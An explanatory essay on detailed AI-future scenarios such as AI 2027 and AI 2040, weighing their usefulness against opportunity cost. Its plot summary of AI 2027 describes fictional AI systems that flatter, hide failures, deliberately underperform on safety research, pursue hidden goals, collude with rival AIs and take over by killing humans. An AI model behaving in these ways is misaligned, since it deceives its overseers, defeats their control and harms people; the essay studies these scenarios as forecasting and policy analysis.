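# Detailed scenarios of the AI future: their value, their opportunity cost, and how to judge the improbable ones

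## What is a detailed AI scenario, and what does it claim?

A detailed AI scenario is a story of one possible future of artificial intelligence, told in order and usually with dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story runs almost month by month from mid-2025 until AI systems far more capable than people either kill nearly everyone or narrowly remain under human direction.

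A forecast, by contrast, states how probable an event is or when someone expects it. "A 30% chance of rain tomorrow" is a forecast, though it doesn't describe what happens if it rains. A trend extrapolation is narrower still, since it only extends a measured trend. *AI 2027* contains one, based on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete at a stated success rate. On METR's figures, the time horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. *AI 2027* projects that if the trend keeps speeding up, AI systems will by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years. The extrapolation gives only that capability and its date, and the espionage, leaked memo and committee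 vote in the story are based on judgement.

Planners in governments and companies also write scenarios, but usually in sets. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) produced a set for advanced AI. In one of its scenarios, firms take years to fit AI into their work and private funding for the largest training facilities runs out. The scenarios in a set contrast with one another so that a planner can test a policy against all of them, and none has to be the most likely. *AI 2027*, by contrast, is a single storyline that forks near the end, and its writers meant it as a prediction. They later wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years.

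### Writing one year at a time

The method goes back to August 2021, when Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote the blog post *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on short future histories (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then conditioned on it (treated everything in it as having happened) to write 2023, and repeated the step until he reached 2026. His test was that he should know of no other storyline that was as detailed and clearly more plausible. A story can pass that test and still be very unlikely, because every equally detailed alternative may be even less likely.

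He gave several reasons for working in this direction. Most writers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, but real events don't unfold toward a chosen ending. Serious discussion of AI at the time was also abstract, and often covered growth rates but rarely described what any given year would look like. Finally, writers sometimes learn by working out a concrete case that a possibility is more or less plausible than it had seemed.

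Kokotajlo reported that he had to make up many things in the scenario, and that repeatedly asking himself what would really happen made it painfully obvious how little he knew. He kept several steps that seemed implausible to him because he could think of nothing better. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the text, and he challenged anyone who held that against him to produce their own storyline from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

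In the post, chatbots become popular in 2022 and the excitement peaks in 2023. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs in 2024, and AI systems reach expert level at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. By 2026, useful AI assistants have arrived and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. The post ends there because Kokotajlo left out his unfinished draft of 2027, in which AI systems take over. He had found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. Five years later, he graded the post himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

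A later note of his shows how readers can misread such a text. When he wrote the story, his median date for advanced AI was about 2029, and one copy of the post was titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. Yet he suspected that many readers who thought such AI was twenty or more years away had found the story about right. They had accepted each year's events without noticing that those events, if they happened, would be strong evidence that much larger changes were close.

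### The plot of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo later joined OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who handled the computing and security forecasts; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. Lifland described the process to Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. He wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team would write one period, then the next, until they reached an ending, and then scrap it and start again. They also drew on around 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

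The scenario centers on a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose American rivals trail it by three to nine months. Its main foreign competitor is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese firm. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research, and AI 2027 measures the speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier." A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In the scenario's model, better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

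| System | Date in the story | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | In internal use from late 2025, on sale in early 2026 | Solves well-specified coding problems very fast, poor at long tasks | 1.5 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost matches the top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Does any coding task the company's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply | 4, reaching 10 in June |
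| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Each copy better at AI research than any human | About 50 |

The multipliers are small relative to the size of the AI workforce, because coding is only part of research and experiments still need computing time. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the team estimates are equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but its multiplier is only 4. In the ending where the race continues, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, and a "superintelligent AI researcher", vastly better than the best human one, in November. Artificial superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows in December, nine months after the superhuman coder.

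Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, which keeps DeepCent only a couple of months behind and gives OpenBrain a reason not to stop. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's control over its own systems weakens. It trains each system to follow a written specification of good conduct, but training can reward only what looks honest to the graders, and nobody can tell whether it is honest except on a narrow range of checkable tasks. Agent-3 flatters people and covers up failures. Agent-4 has goals of its own and works against the company. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. In October 2027 someone leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

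The story splits into two endings at the committee's vote, which is 6–4 in favor of carrying on in one and 6–4 against in the other. In the "race" ending, the company carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials. A robot economy follows in 2028. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems broker a peace between their governments that is really a bargain between the two systems, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost all humans with biological weapons.

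In the "slowdown" ending, the company cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and brings in outside researchers. It catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts the system down. It then builds a line of models that reason in readable English. The first, Safer-1, has a multiplier of 20, compared with the 70 Agent-4 had reached, and the company gives up its lead over DeepCent. The government compensates by giving the company its American rivals' computing power. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and is apparently safe. A treaty with China follows, as in the other ending, but here only the Chinese systems have goals their makers did not intend.

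Five forecasts support the story, covering computing power, timelines, takeoff (the speed of progress after automated coding), AI goals and security. The timelines forecast starts from METR's trend and adds estimates of the gap between METR's test tasks and real work. The takeoff forecast first estimates how long each step between milestones would take if only humans worked on the software, then estimates how much AI assistance would shorten it. A step that would take humans five years would take six months if AI made the work ten times faster on average.

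By Lifland's account to Filan, the story is only partly a dramatisation of these models' output. Dean finished much of the computing forecast early, and the team put its numbers straight into the text. The goals forecast began as a list of hypotheses, from which the team picked the most likely one for the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained reasoning the team had already done, although the takeoff work did affect the spacing of the milestones. Moving the whole story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. The timelines forecast therefore supports 2027 as a possibility, but the team did not derive the year from it.

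### What the authors claimed for it

The foreword to *AI 2027* describes the scenario as one of many possible futures and as the team's "best guess", written to predict as accurately as they could. The team called this task impossible and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war. They wrote in the PDF edition that much of the text is guesswork. They considered the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded because it mostly extends existing trends. They thought AI's progress from research engineer to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, could plausibly be five times slower or faster. They also said the scenario is not a recommendation. They think the scenario's committee should vote to slow down, but they disagree with many of the other choices in the slowdown ending, which they wrote as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that point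 on.

The year in the title has caused the most confusion, because "most likely date" can mean two different things. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the mode, which is the single most likely year for something to happen, from the median, which is the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened. If a parcel has a 30% chance of coming on Tuesday, 15% on Wednesday, 15% on Thursday and the rest spread over the following fortnight, the mode is Tuesday and the median is Thursday. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because the technology could arrive decades later than expected but no earlier than today.

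For the team, 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median had also been 2027 when the project began, but it had slipped to 2028 by publication, and his colleagues' medians ran from the late 2020s into the early 2030s. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander said they kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would be annoying. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events move faster in it than in roughly four out of five of the futures the team considered. All this was public from the first day, but the title reached more people than the caveats did, and in November 2025 the team added a paragraph on the point to the foreword.

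The plot is also a "best guess" only in a limited sense. Lifland told Filan that the team wrote what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, whether the AI systems turn against their makers and how much governments intervene. They filled in smaller details that they knew were improbable. He gave the specific goals they assigned to their AI systems perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. They also did not choose the most likely event at every step, which would have made the story too calm. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any one month. If the months are independent, it has about a 60% chance of happening at least once in thirty months, but a writer who always picks the more likely outcome for each month will never include it. Lifland thought that the team had, if anything, included too few such surprises.

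A scenario contains core claims, which its main conclusion depends on, and incidental details, which could be false without affecting that conclusion. If a neighbour warns that the old boiler will burst in January and ruin the blue carpet, the bursting is a core claim and the carpet's colour is an incidental detail. The main conclusion of *AI 2027* is, roughly, that a company racing to automate AI research could lose control of the result. It depends on three core claims: AI greatly speeds up AI research, the resulting systems acquire goals their makers neither intended nor can reliably detect, and the people in charge press on anyway. The scenario's 6–4 vote is incidental. On Lifland's account, so is the biological weapon, because he thinks the outcome is settled once everyone defers to systems with the wrong goals.

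Some parts are harder to classify as core claims or incidental details. In March 2027 OpenBrain lets its systems reason in long strings of numbers, which humans cannot read, instead of English text. The team noted that another opaque medium would serve the plot as well, so the particular technique is incidental. But they also wrote that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, so the opacity is close to a core claim. The year matters little to someone asking whether such a loss of control could happen at all, but a lot to someone deciding what to do before the end of 2027.

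### Two disputes

People object to this kind of work for different reasons, and some doubt that it is worth doing. *AI 2027* took three people most of their working time for many months, which they could have spent drafting laws or doing safety research. The first reply to Tremlett's (2026) forum thread on the team's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came from a reader who had always struggled to understand who such documents are for.

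Other readers grant that the exercise may be useful but ask how far to believe the result. They start with a prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. Someone who lives where it rains one day in three has a prior of a third for rain today, before looking at the sky. In April 2025, many people's prior for superintelligence by December 2027 was very low, and their prior for the full story, including the theft, the leak and the vote, must have been lower. The authors would agree that the full story is improbable. They and these readers disagree over how much that counts against the few core claims, and over how to respond to a danger that looks unlikely at first sight.

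## What can detail do that an abstract argument cannot?

Most people who defend detailed scenarios claim that a story explains a view of the future better than a list of assumptions does, that writing one exposes gaps in a plan, and that readers who disagree will answer with accounts of their own. They don't claim that the details will come true. A story with dates also lets people check later whether the writer was right.

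### One sample from a wide distribution

A forecaster who has thought about AI for years has a probability distribution over many futures, which differ in unknowns such as how much AI speeds up research, how governments react and what goals AI systems acquire. She can explain the distribution by describing these unknowns and how they affect one another, or she can write up one sample from it, a complete future picked roughly in proportion to its probability. Defenders of detailed scenarios recommend the sample because people who explain the dangers of AI to outsiders report that the outsiders want a concrete account of how the harm would happen, from beginning to end.

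Similarly, most chess teachers would show a beginner a full game rather than explain what share of games end in a draw and how the opening affects the endgame. The beginner learns how a game goes, even though nobody is likely to play exactly that game again.

If a scenario's details are meant to help readers understand, not to predict, a wrong detail does little harm. Showing that nobody will leak a memo to the *New York Times* in October 2027 doesn't undermine the point of *AI 2027*. But by the same reasoning, the writers can't take much credit when such a detail comes true. This reasoning also applies only to incidental details. The core claims have to be reasonable even if the story is only meant to explain, because a story based on a badly mistaken view of which futures are likely teaches readers that view.

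A single scenario can't show how widely the possible futures vary. Kokotajlo accepted this when he spoke to the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025). He called the probability of literally this scenario "extremely small" and hoped that other people's scenarios would give readers a tree of possible futures. He said some readers had thought the team was announcing what would happen, though he thought most had not. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a later interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said millions of people had read the scenario, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. That is strong evidence of reach, but it doesn't show whether those readers came away with a sense of the range of possible futures or only the one story.

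*AI 2027* was offered as its team's best guess, so it also isn't quite a random sample. Readers can criticise a best guess if another event was more likely, but to criticise a sample, they have to show that the distribution behind it was wrong, which is hard to do from one draw. Defenders would make the story very hard to criticise if they called it a sample when a detail looked improbable and a best guess when one looked good.

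### What the writers learned

Kokotajlo also writes scenarios to find things out. He told Sun that working through *What 2026 looks like* year by year made him ask how chatbots would reply once millions of people began asking about the chatbots' feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers and that customers would then demand more personality. An unpublished scenario from his time at OpenAI led him to the idea that companies that fall a few months behind the leader gain a reason to call for safety rules, because rules would slow the leader down.

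His favourite example came from the war games the team played whenever its draft reached the strangest parts of 2027. In one game the players had their AI systems build a lie detector that worked on people, something nobody on the team had been thinking about before. Treaties became easier, since each country could use it every day to check whether the other's leaders knew of any cheating. But the president also began testing officials for loyalty, and many failed, which set off a coup and a countercoup.

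In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander listed what had changed his mind. One item was about open models, which anyone can download and run, and which some people hope will keep the leading companies in check. In 2025 these models were a year or two behind the best private ones, and in the scenario AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in only about that time. So when the leading company's systems pass human level, the open models are only somewhat better than those of 2025 and too weak to keep anyone in check.

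These are hypotheses, and the conclusion about open models depends entirely on the two durations. But it's easy to believe both that open models are a safeguard and that takeoff will be very fast, and not notice the conflict until you put them on the same timeline. The lie detector is better evidence for the value of war games than of writing, because it took several players with opposing interests to think of it and then misuse it.

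### Testing a plan by writing it out

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* turns this experience into a test for policy proposals. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, following the plan through the events it is supposed to handle and repeatedly asking what happens next. Governments usually try out a policy in several contrasting futures instead. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, gives British officials five.

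The team expects the exercise to expose six kinds of weakness. Some proposals are "applause lights", appeals to values that nobody opposes. A call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do a wide range of tasks as people can) may turn out to contain few specifics once its supporter has to describe who does what. Other proposals rest on bad analogies. A government might plan to retrain displaced workers because earlier waves of automation created new jobs. But if AI does all office work, those workers have to move into manual jobs, and the writer must then decide how many such jobs exist and how soon automated researchers will build robots to do them.

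A proposal can also have a goal whose consequences nobody has examined. The essayist Gwern asked people who want to beat China to AGI, "Then what?" If America gets there a year ahead, it could sabotage the Chinese program, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China catches up, and the goal "win the race" doesn't specify which. Optimistic assumptions are another weakness, especially the assumption that somebody will act against their own interests for no stated reason. To catch these, the team asks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that each actor has already done whatever serves it best, given what the others are doing. For example, two countries that sign an AI treaty after racing each other will probably look for ways around it.

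Other plans don't address the main problem. The team's example is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. Liability might have prevented some risky products earlier in *AI 2027*, but it doesn't help OpenBrain decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with a Chinese rival close behind. The remaining weakness is that the story contradicts itself or the policy.

Passing the test isn't enough to make a policy good. The team compares the test to requiring builders to submit a blueprint and cost estimate with their bids. The client needs these documents to weed out unrealistic bids, but doesn't award the contract to everyone who submits them.

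The result also depends on which story the writer chooses. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a future in which courts still work and liability matters a lot. AI Futures Project concedes this and says the two sides can then argue over which future is more plausible. One reader replied that the equilibrium question fails for governments that act on ego or whim. The post allows for irrational actors if the writer explains why they act that way, but that leaves the writer plenty of freedom.

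Several of these faults can be found without a scenario. Gwern pointed one out in two words, and a sceptical economist could make the point about retraining in a paragraph. The case for a full story is stronger where the order and timing of events matter, as they did in an inconsistency the team found in its own plan.

The team was writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. Neither government trusts the other, and each would gain by continuing in secret, so a robust agreement needs some way for each to see what the other is doing with its AI chips. Much of the technology for this didn't exist, and Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), estimates that it would take one to two years to get ready. If it takes two years, a pause that begins in January 2029 requires engineers to start by January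 2027, when neither government may have any intention of pausing.

So the team added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American program that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. The change also affected what the team wanted done in the real world, because if the technology has to exist before any treaty, people need to start work on it without waiting for one. Alexander has since recommended grants to organisations building it, and Kokotajlo, speaking to Rodriguez and Cox, urged hardware engineers to join them.

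Writing the story seems to have helped the team notice the verification problem. The team included people who had thought about AI treaties for years, but by its own account they noticed the problem only when they had to put the events in order. The evidence is limited to that account, and the team could have found the problem without a story. Arms-control negotiators have always known that treaties need verification, and a project manager working backward from the signing date would have found the same gap.

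Finding a flaw in a plan doesn't help if the planners ignore it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played a war game in which the officer playing the Americans put his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. They dismissed the result because they believed the real Americans didn't know the Japanese fleet was coming. The Americans did know, and attacked as the officer had.

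### The promised plan

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario that the team was testing, on 9 July 2026. The story centres on a choice the American president faces after the 2028 election. The president can race ahead (Plan D), slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China (Plan C), slow down while also holding China back through export controls or sabotage (Plan B), make a verified deal (Plan A) or shut development down (Plan S). The team recommends Plan A.

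Much of the added detail explains how the deal would work. The two governments control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that some centres would only serve customers, who would keep their privacy. The connections between chips in these centres would be too slow for efficient training. The other centres would train new models and publish everything they did. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first verification hardware would cost under ten billion dollars, and the system would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

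The details also limit how long the slowdown can last. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, the team calculates that it would take somewhat more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and rapidly reaches superintelligence. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose in about that time, which is one reason the plan lets AI development continue instead of stopping it for fifty years.

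Critics have used the same details against the plan. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, points out that the deal holds back software while the world's computing power keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He cites the team's estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and could take less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure of three times faster per tenfold increase, which would shorten the year to about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040.

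As a safeguard, the plan would fit new data centres with kill switches that either government could use if the deal broke down. In case someone tampers with the switches, America could also build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Because the plan gives quantities and years, Davidson could go beyond saying that stockpiled chips make a collapse of the deal more dangerous and estimate how much more. This is an advantage over a vaguer proposal, though a treaty proposal without a story could contain the same numbers.

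Other objections concern problems that writing the scenario failed to expose. Alexander explains that the team stipulated that America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country acts according to its interests. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. By the team's own standard, the story should have followed Washington's incentive to refuse, especially since the plan depends on Washington more than on any other government. The team can fairly reply that a recommendation has to show what happens if people follow it. Its members also don't expect people to follow it, and put the chance of something like Plan A at between 5% and 20%.

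Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls the plan only half of a deal because it explains at length how governments would see all computing use but contains no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story until China signs. He thinks America should regulate its own companies first, since this may be easier and would make a deal with China more likely. The team had worked on the scenario for most of a year without arriving at that order of events.

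### Do rivals write their own?

Alexander hoped that *AI 2027* would be concrete enough for people to call it totally wrong and write something themselves. Taylor Lunt, a programmer, opened his reply, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), with that remark. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will not have automated AI research or outperformed most coders, and that language models will still reason in text. He also expects that Chinese spies won't have stolen a model, that no committee with the power to pause AI will have debated doing so, and that the market for AI companions will have at least doubled. His main reason is that language models handle recall and step-by-step logic well but can't make the unexpected connections behind good jokes and scientific breakthroughs, which he blames on their architecture.

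Lunt also looked in the takeoff forecast for where he disagreed. For the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, the team gave a 15% chance that no further work would be needed. Otherwise, they allowed about four years of human work, which AI help would cut to a few months. They got the four years by averaging three cases, to which they had given probabilities of 25%, 30% and 30%. Lunt asked why any of these should be 30% and not 0.001%, and concluded that the numbers were intuition with mathematics added. He readily admits that his own predictions are intuition too. But he was disputing a particular number in a particular step, which people rarely do when they argue about whether AI is overhyped.

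Lunt, however, wrote a list, and much of it consists of denials. Kokotajlo told Sun that two people who write stories with dates can find the point where the stories diverge, and so learn what they disagree about and when events will settle it. Readers can score a list like Lunt's at the end of 2027, but they can't see as easily where it diverges from someone else's forecast.

Few people have written full rival stories. The team ran a contest and received about fifteen entries, mostly poor. In one, life continues as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out and takes over. Kokotajlo admires Rudolf Laine's *The History of the Future*, and he told Lawfare he was pleased to see *Europe 2031*, which *AI 2027* had clearly inspired. But in July 2026 the team wrote in a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, that nobody had publicly worked through any other plan in nearly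 as much depth, and that it was considering cash prizes for further research.

Few people write detailed scenarios, probably in part because of the effort, though Kokotajlo has run sessions in which people write a short one in three hours and then tape the scenarios to a wall in order of how fast AI advances in them. He thinks many employees of AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy building AI to write about it. He would most like to read scenarios by optimists, and he complained to Sun that Sam Altman's sketch of the coming years gave dates but left out how anyone would make the AI safe or who would control it.

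Detailed scenarios have so far drawn far more objections than alternatives. The objections are useful, but the shortage of alternatives gives the existing plan an unfair advantage. Alexander wants readers to treat Plan A as a minimum standard and ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome as good. A proposal may look worse on that test merely because nobody spent a year writing it up. The same problem arises within *AI 2040*. One of its writers acknowledged, in a reply to readers of AI Futures Project's announcement, that he had given Plans B and S less detail and left their endings ambiguous.

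### Four costs and their remedies

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges four drawbacks of scenarios. One is that readers get hung up on specifics, because a story doesn't show which parts the writers are sure of or which ones matter to the conclusion. It would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" and then continue the story. The paper's remedy is footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements. This works for readers as determined as Lunt, though even he didn't read all 193 pages. Within days of the launch of *AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten reported that many people had missed the supplements. A short list of core claims at the top of the story would probably reach more readers.

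Stories also take a long time to read, so the team advises giving busy policymakers a list of main ideas they can scan. It then published *AI 2040* without an executive summary, and a reader, hardlyworking1, wrote one in *Executive summary*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that most people who discuss the plan won't read it and will reduce it to a few sentences about slowing down and making a deal with China. If he is right, the team would do better to write that short version itself.

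The remedy for false confidence has worked better. Writers can become surer of a view by making it concrete, even while they skip the confusing parts, and the team relies on outside reviewers to notice those gaps. Davidson and the critic who pointed out the missing decision procedures each noticed one within weeks. The team also claims that writing a scenario leaves the writer less confused than making an abstract argument would. This is plausible, but the team offers no comparison of the two.

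The team considers anchoring perhaps the biggest drawback of detailed scenarios. A best guess about the future may still be unlikely, and people tend to rate an event as more probable once they can easily imagine it. The team recommends policies that would work in many futures, and it writes several scenarios with different starting points. It deliberately moved the default arrival of superintelligence from 2027 in the first scenario to 2030 in the second. But both scenarios centre on a race between America and China. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that this reinforces a harmful idea, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. A team can easily change the dates in its next scenario, but it's much less likely to question an assumption that all its members share. It needs rival accounts for that, and few people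 have written them.

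## Does writing scenarios use effort that should go to action?

Each rival account would take skilled people months to write, and some people in AI safety think the field has already spent too much effort on them. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel made this complaint on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. He saw extremely detailed scenarios becoming prestigious around effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. He agreed that AI would be big and that AGI was plausibly close, but he felt that the field was "quite close to the limits of the knowable" and dismissed 80% of the EA discussion on the subject as "larp" (live-action role-play).

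His post was mainly about what people can predict, and the replies turned it into a dispute about effort. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Few people can do good work on AI risk, so their time is scarce.
2. They can't predict most details of how AI will develop.
3. Most of the details would not change anyone's decision.
4. Other work by the same people would do more good at the margin, meaning with the next hour they have to spend.
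5. So they should spend fewer of their hours on detailed scenarios.

The opportunity cost of writing scenarios is the value of the best thing the writers could have done with the same time. The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, because someone can accept the first three and still write scenarios if a story with many wrong details explains the risk better than anything else they could produce. The words "at the margin" also matter, because the fifth scenario may not be worth writing even if the first widely read one was.

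Gietelink Oldenziel supported the second premise with his impression of past predictions. He wrote that some people had got a few large things right, but the details didn't fit on closer inspection, and many others who were paying attention had made the same large predictions. If he is right, attentive readers learned little from the detailed work.

One reader called the new scenarios a pendulum swing, after years in which outsiders were frustrated that people worried about AI wouldn't go into detail. Two years earlier, there had been hardly any specific scenario work. Another reader defended *AI 2027* as communication, arguing that listeners ask for a concrete story. A third agreed with the complaint and wanted more people to plan for a sudden shift in political will or talk with policymakers directly. This reader admired the *AI 2027* team but suspected that it spent too much time on long-form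 forecasting and too little on meeting important people, building a presence in Washington and forming policy recommendations.

Another reader objected to the goal of accuracy. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions, had been tested mostly on events less than a year away, and this reader had always doubted that their skill would carry over to longer periods. The reader recommended strategic foresight, in which planners test a policy against a set of contrasting scenarios. *Foresight for AGI Safety Strategy* (jacquesthibs, 2022) had proposed using this method for AI, by watching for early signs of each future and preparing policy documents and demonstrations for whichever arrives. The objection is to relying on a single best guess. Strategic foresight also requires writing scenarios, possibly more of them, so switching to it would free up little time.

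### When a better forecast changes nothing

The third premise, that most details would change no decision, can be made exact with the idea of value of information: how much better a decision is expected to turn out because someone learned something first. Suppose an organisation has to choose between an emergency plan, which helps only if advanced AI comes soon, and a patient plan, such as training people for careers in government, which helps mostly if it comes late. The benefits, in arbitrary units, are:

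| | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 10 | 0 |
| Patient plan | 2 | 5 |

Let *p* be the probability that AI comes soon. The emergency plan has an expected value of 10*p*. The patient plan has an expected value of 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 3*p*. The two are equal when 13*p* = 5, so *p* is 5/13, or about 38%. Below that probability, the organisation should choose the patient plan.

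If the organisation starts with a probability of 20%, the emergency plan is worth 2 and the patient plan 4.4. Suppose a year of excellent research raises the probability to 30%. The plans are then worth 3 and 4.1, so the organisation still chooses the patient plan. The research may be correct and interesting, but it was worth nothing for this decision. If it had raised the probability to 50%, the plans would be worth 5 and 3.5, and switching to the emergency plan would gain 1.5.

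The 1.5 overstates the research's value, though, because nobody knows the result in advance. If the organisation's estimate today is 20%, the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%, since otherwise it should already have a different estimate. Say the research has a one-in-four chance of pointing to 50% and a three-in-four chance of pointing to 10%. Only the first result changes the plan, so the research is worth a quarter of 1.5, or 0.375. Someone who could use the same year to improve the patient plan by more than 0.375 should do that instead.

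Even a perfect forecast has limited value, and forecasts help most when a decision is already close. For an organisation that starts at 20%, a perfect forecast would be worth 1.6, because in one case out of five the organisation would collect 10 instead of 2. For one that starts at the 38% threshold, it would be worth about 3.1.

The forum post *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* prompted a debate on this question. On one view, additional forecasting is wasted if a person's estimate already favours direct work and no likely evidence would change that. One reply pointed to the Future Fund, a large grant-maker, now defunct, that was then offering prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. If someone persuaded it that catastrophe was very likely, it might spend almost all its money on AI. A change of estimate that matters little to a researcher choosing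 next month's project can therefore matter a great deal to a foundation.

The calculation also treats the two plans as fixed, which is its least fair assumption about scenarios. If writing out the patient plan as a story reveals a missing step, adding that step might raise the plan's benefit from 2 to 4 if AI comes soon. At a 20% chance of AI coming soon, the gain is 0.4, slightly more than the gain from researching the probability, even though nobody's estimate has changed. AI Futures Project made this sort of gain when it added an early verification programme to *AI 2040*. The story's treaty date may well be wrong without making the programme less useful. So the third premise is a much stronger objection to using scenarios as predictions than to using them to improve plans.

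### The 2026 dispute over forecasting funds

Funders have given forecasting far more money than three people would need to write a story, so it's reasonable to look there for decisions it has changed. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a forecaster whom other participants call Marcus (not the AI critic Gary Marcus) argued that almost none can be found. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market site, for about a year, and had made a mid-five-figure sum on real-money markets. He estimated that EA funders had put nearly $100 million into forecasting, including tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI).

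Marcus compared forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose fans look for problems it might solve. He thought that if forecasts were very useful, funders would pay teams to answer important questions, but most of the money had gone to platforms and tools. Other EA causes had produced results, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by malaria nets, and AI bills that passed or nearly passed. He accepted that gambling on forecasting may have been sensible at first, but argued that a funder who gambles on big successes has to stop when they don't come.

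He said people keep forecasting because it is a game that lets them feel they are improving the world's knowledge while they move some market from 57% to 53%. He estimated that the community had put thousands of person-years into it, perhaps most of them part-time.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, answered him in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, after declaring his obvious interest. He said that FRI had informed AI companies' policies for handling more capable systems, advised senior American national security officials, and informed research at British and American agencies. He could share few details publicly. FRI had mostly given its case studies to its funders and let them judge.

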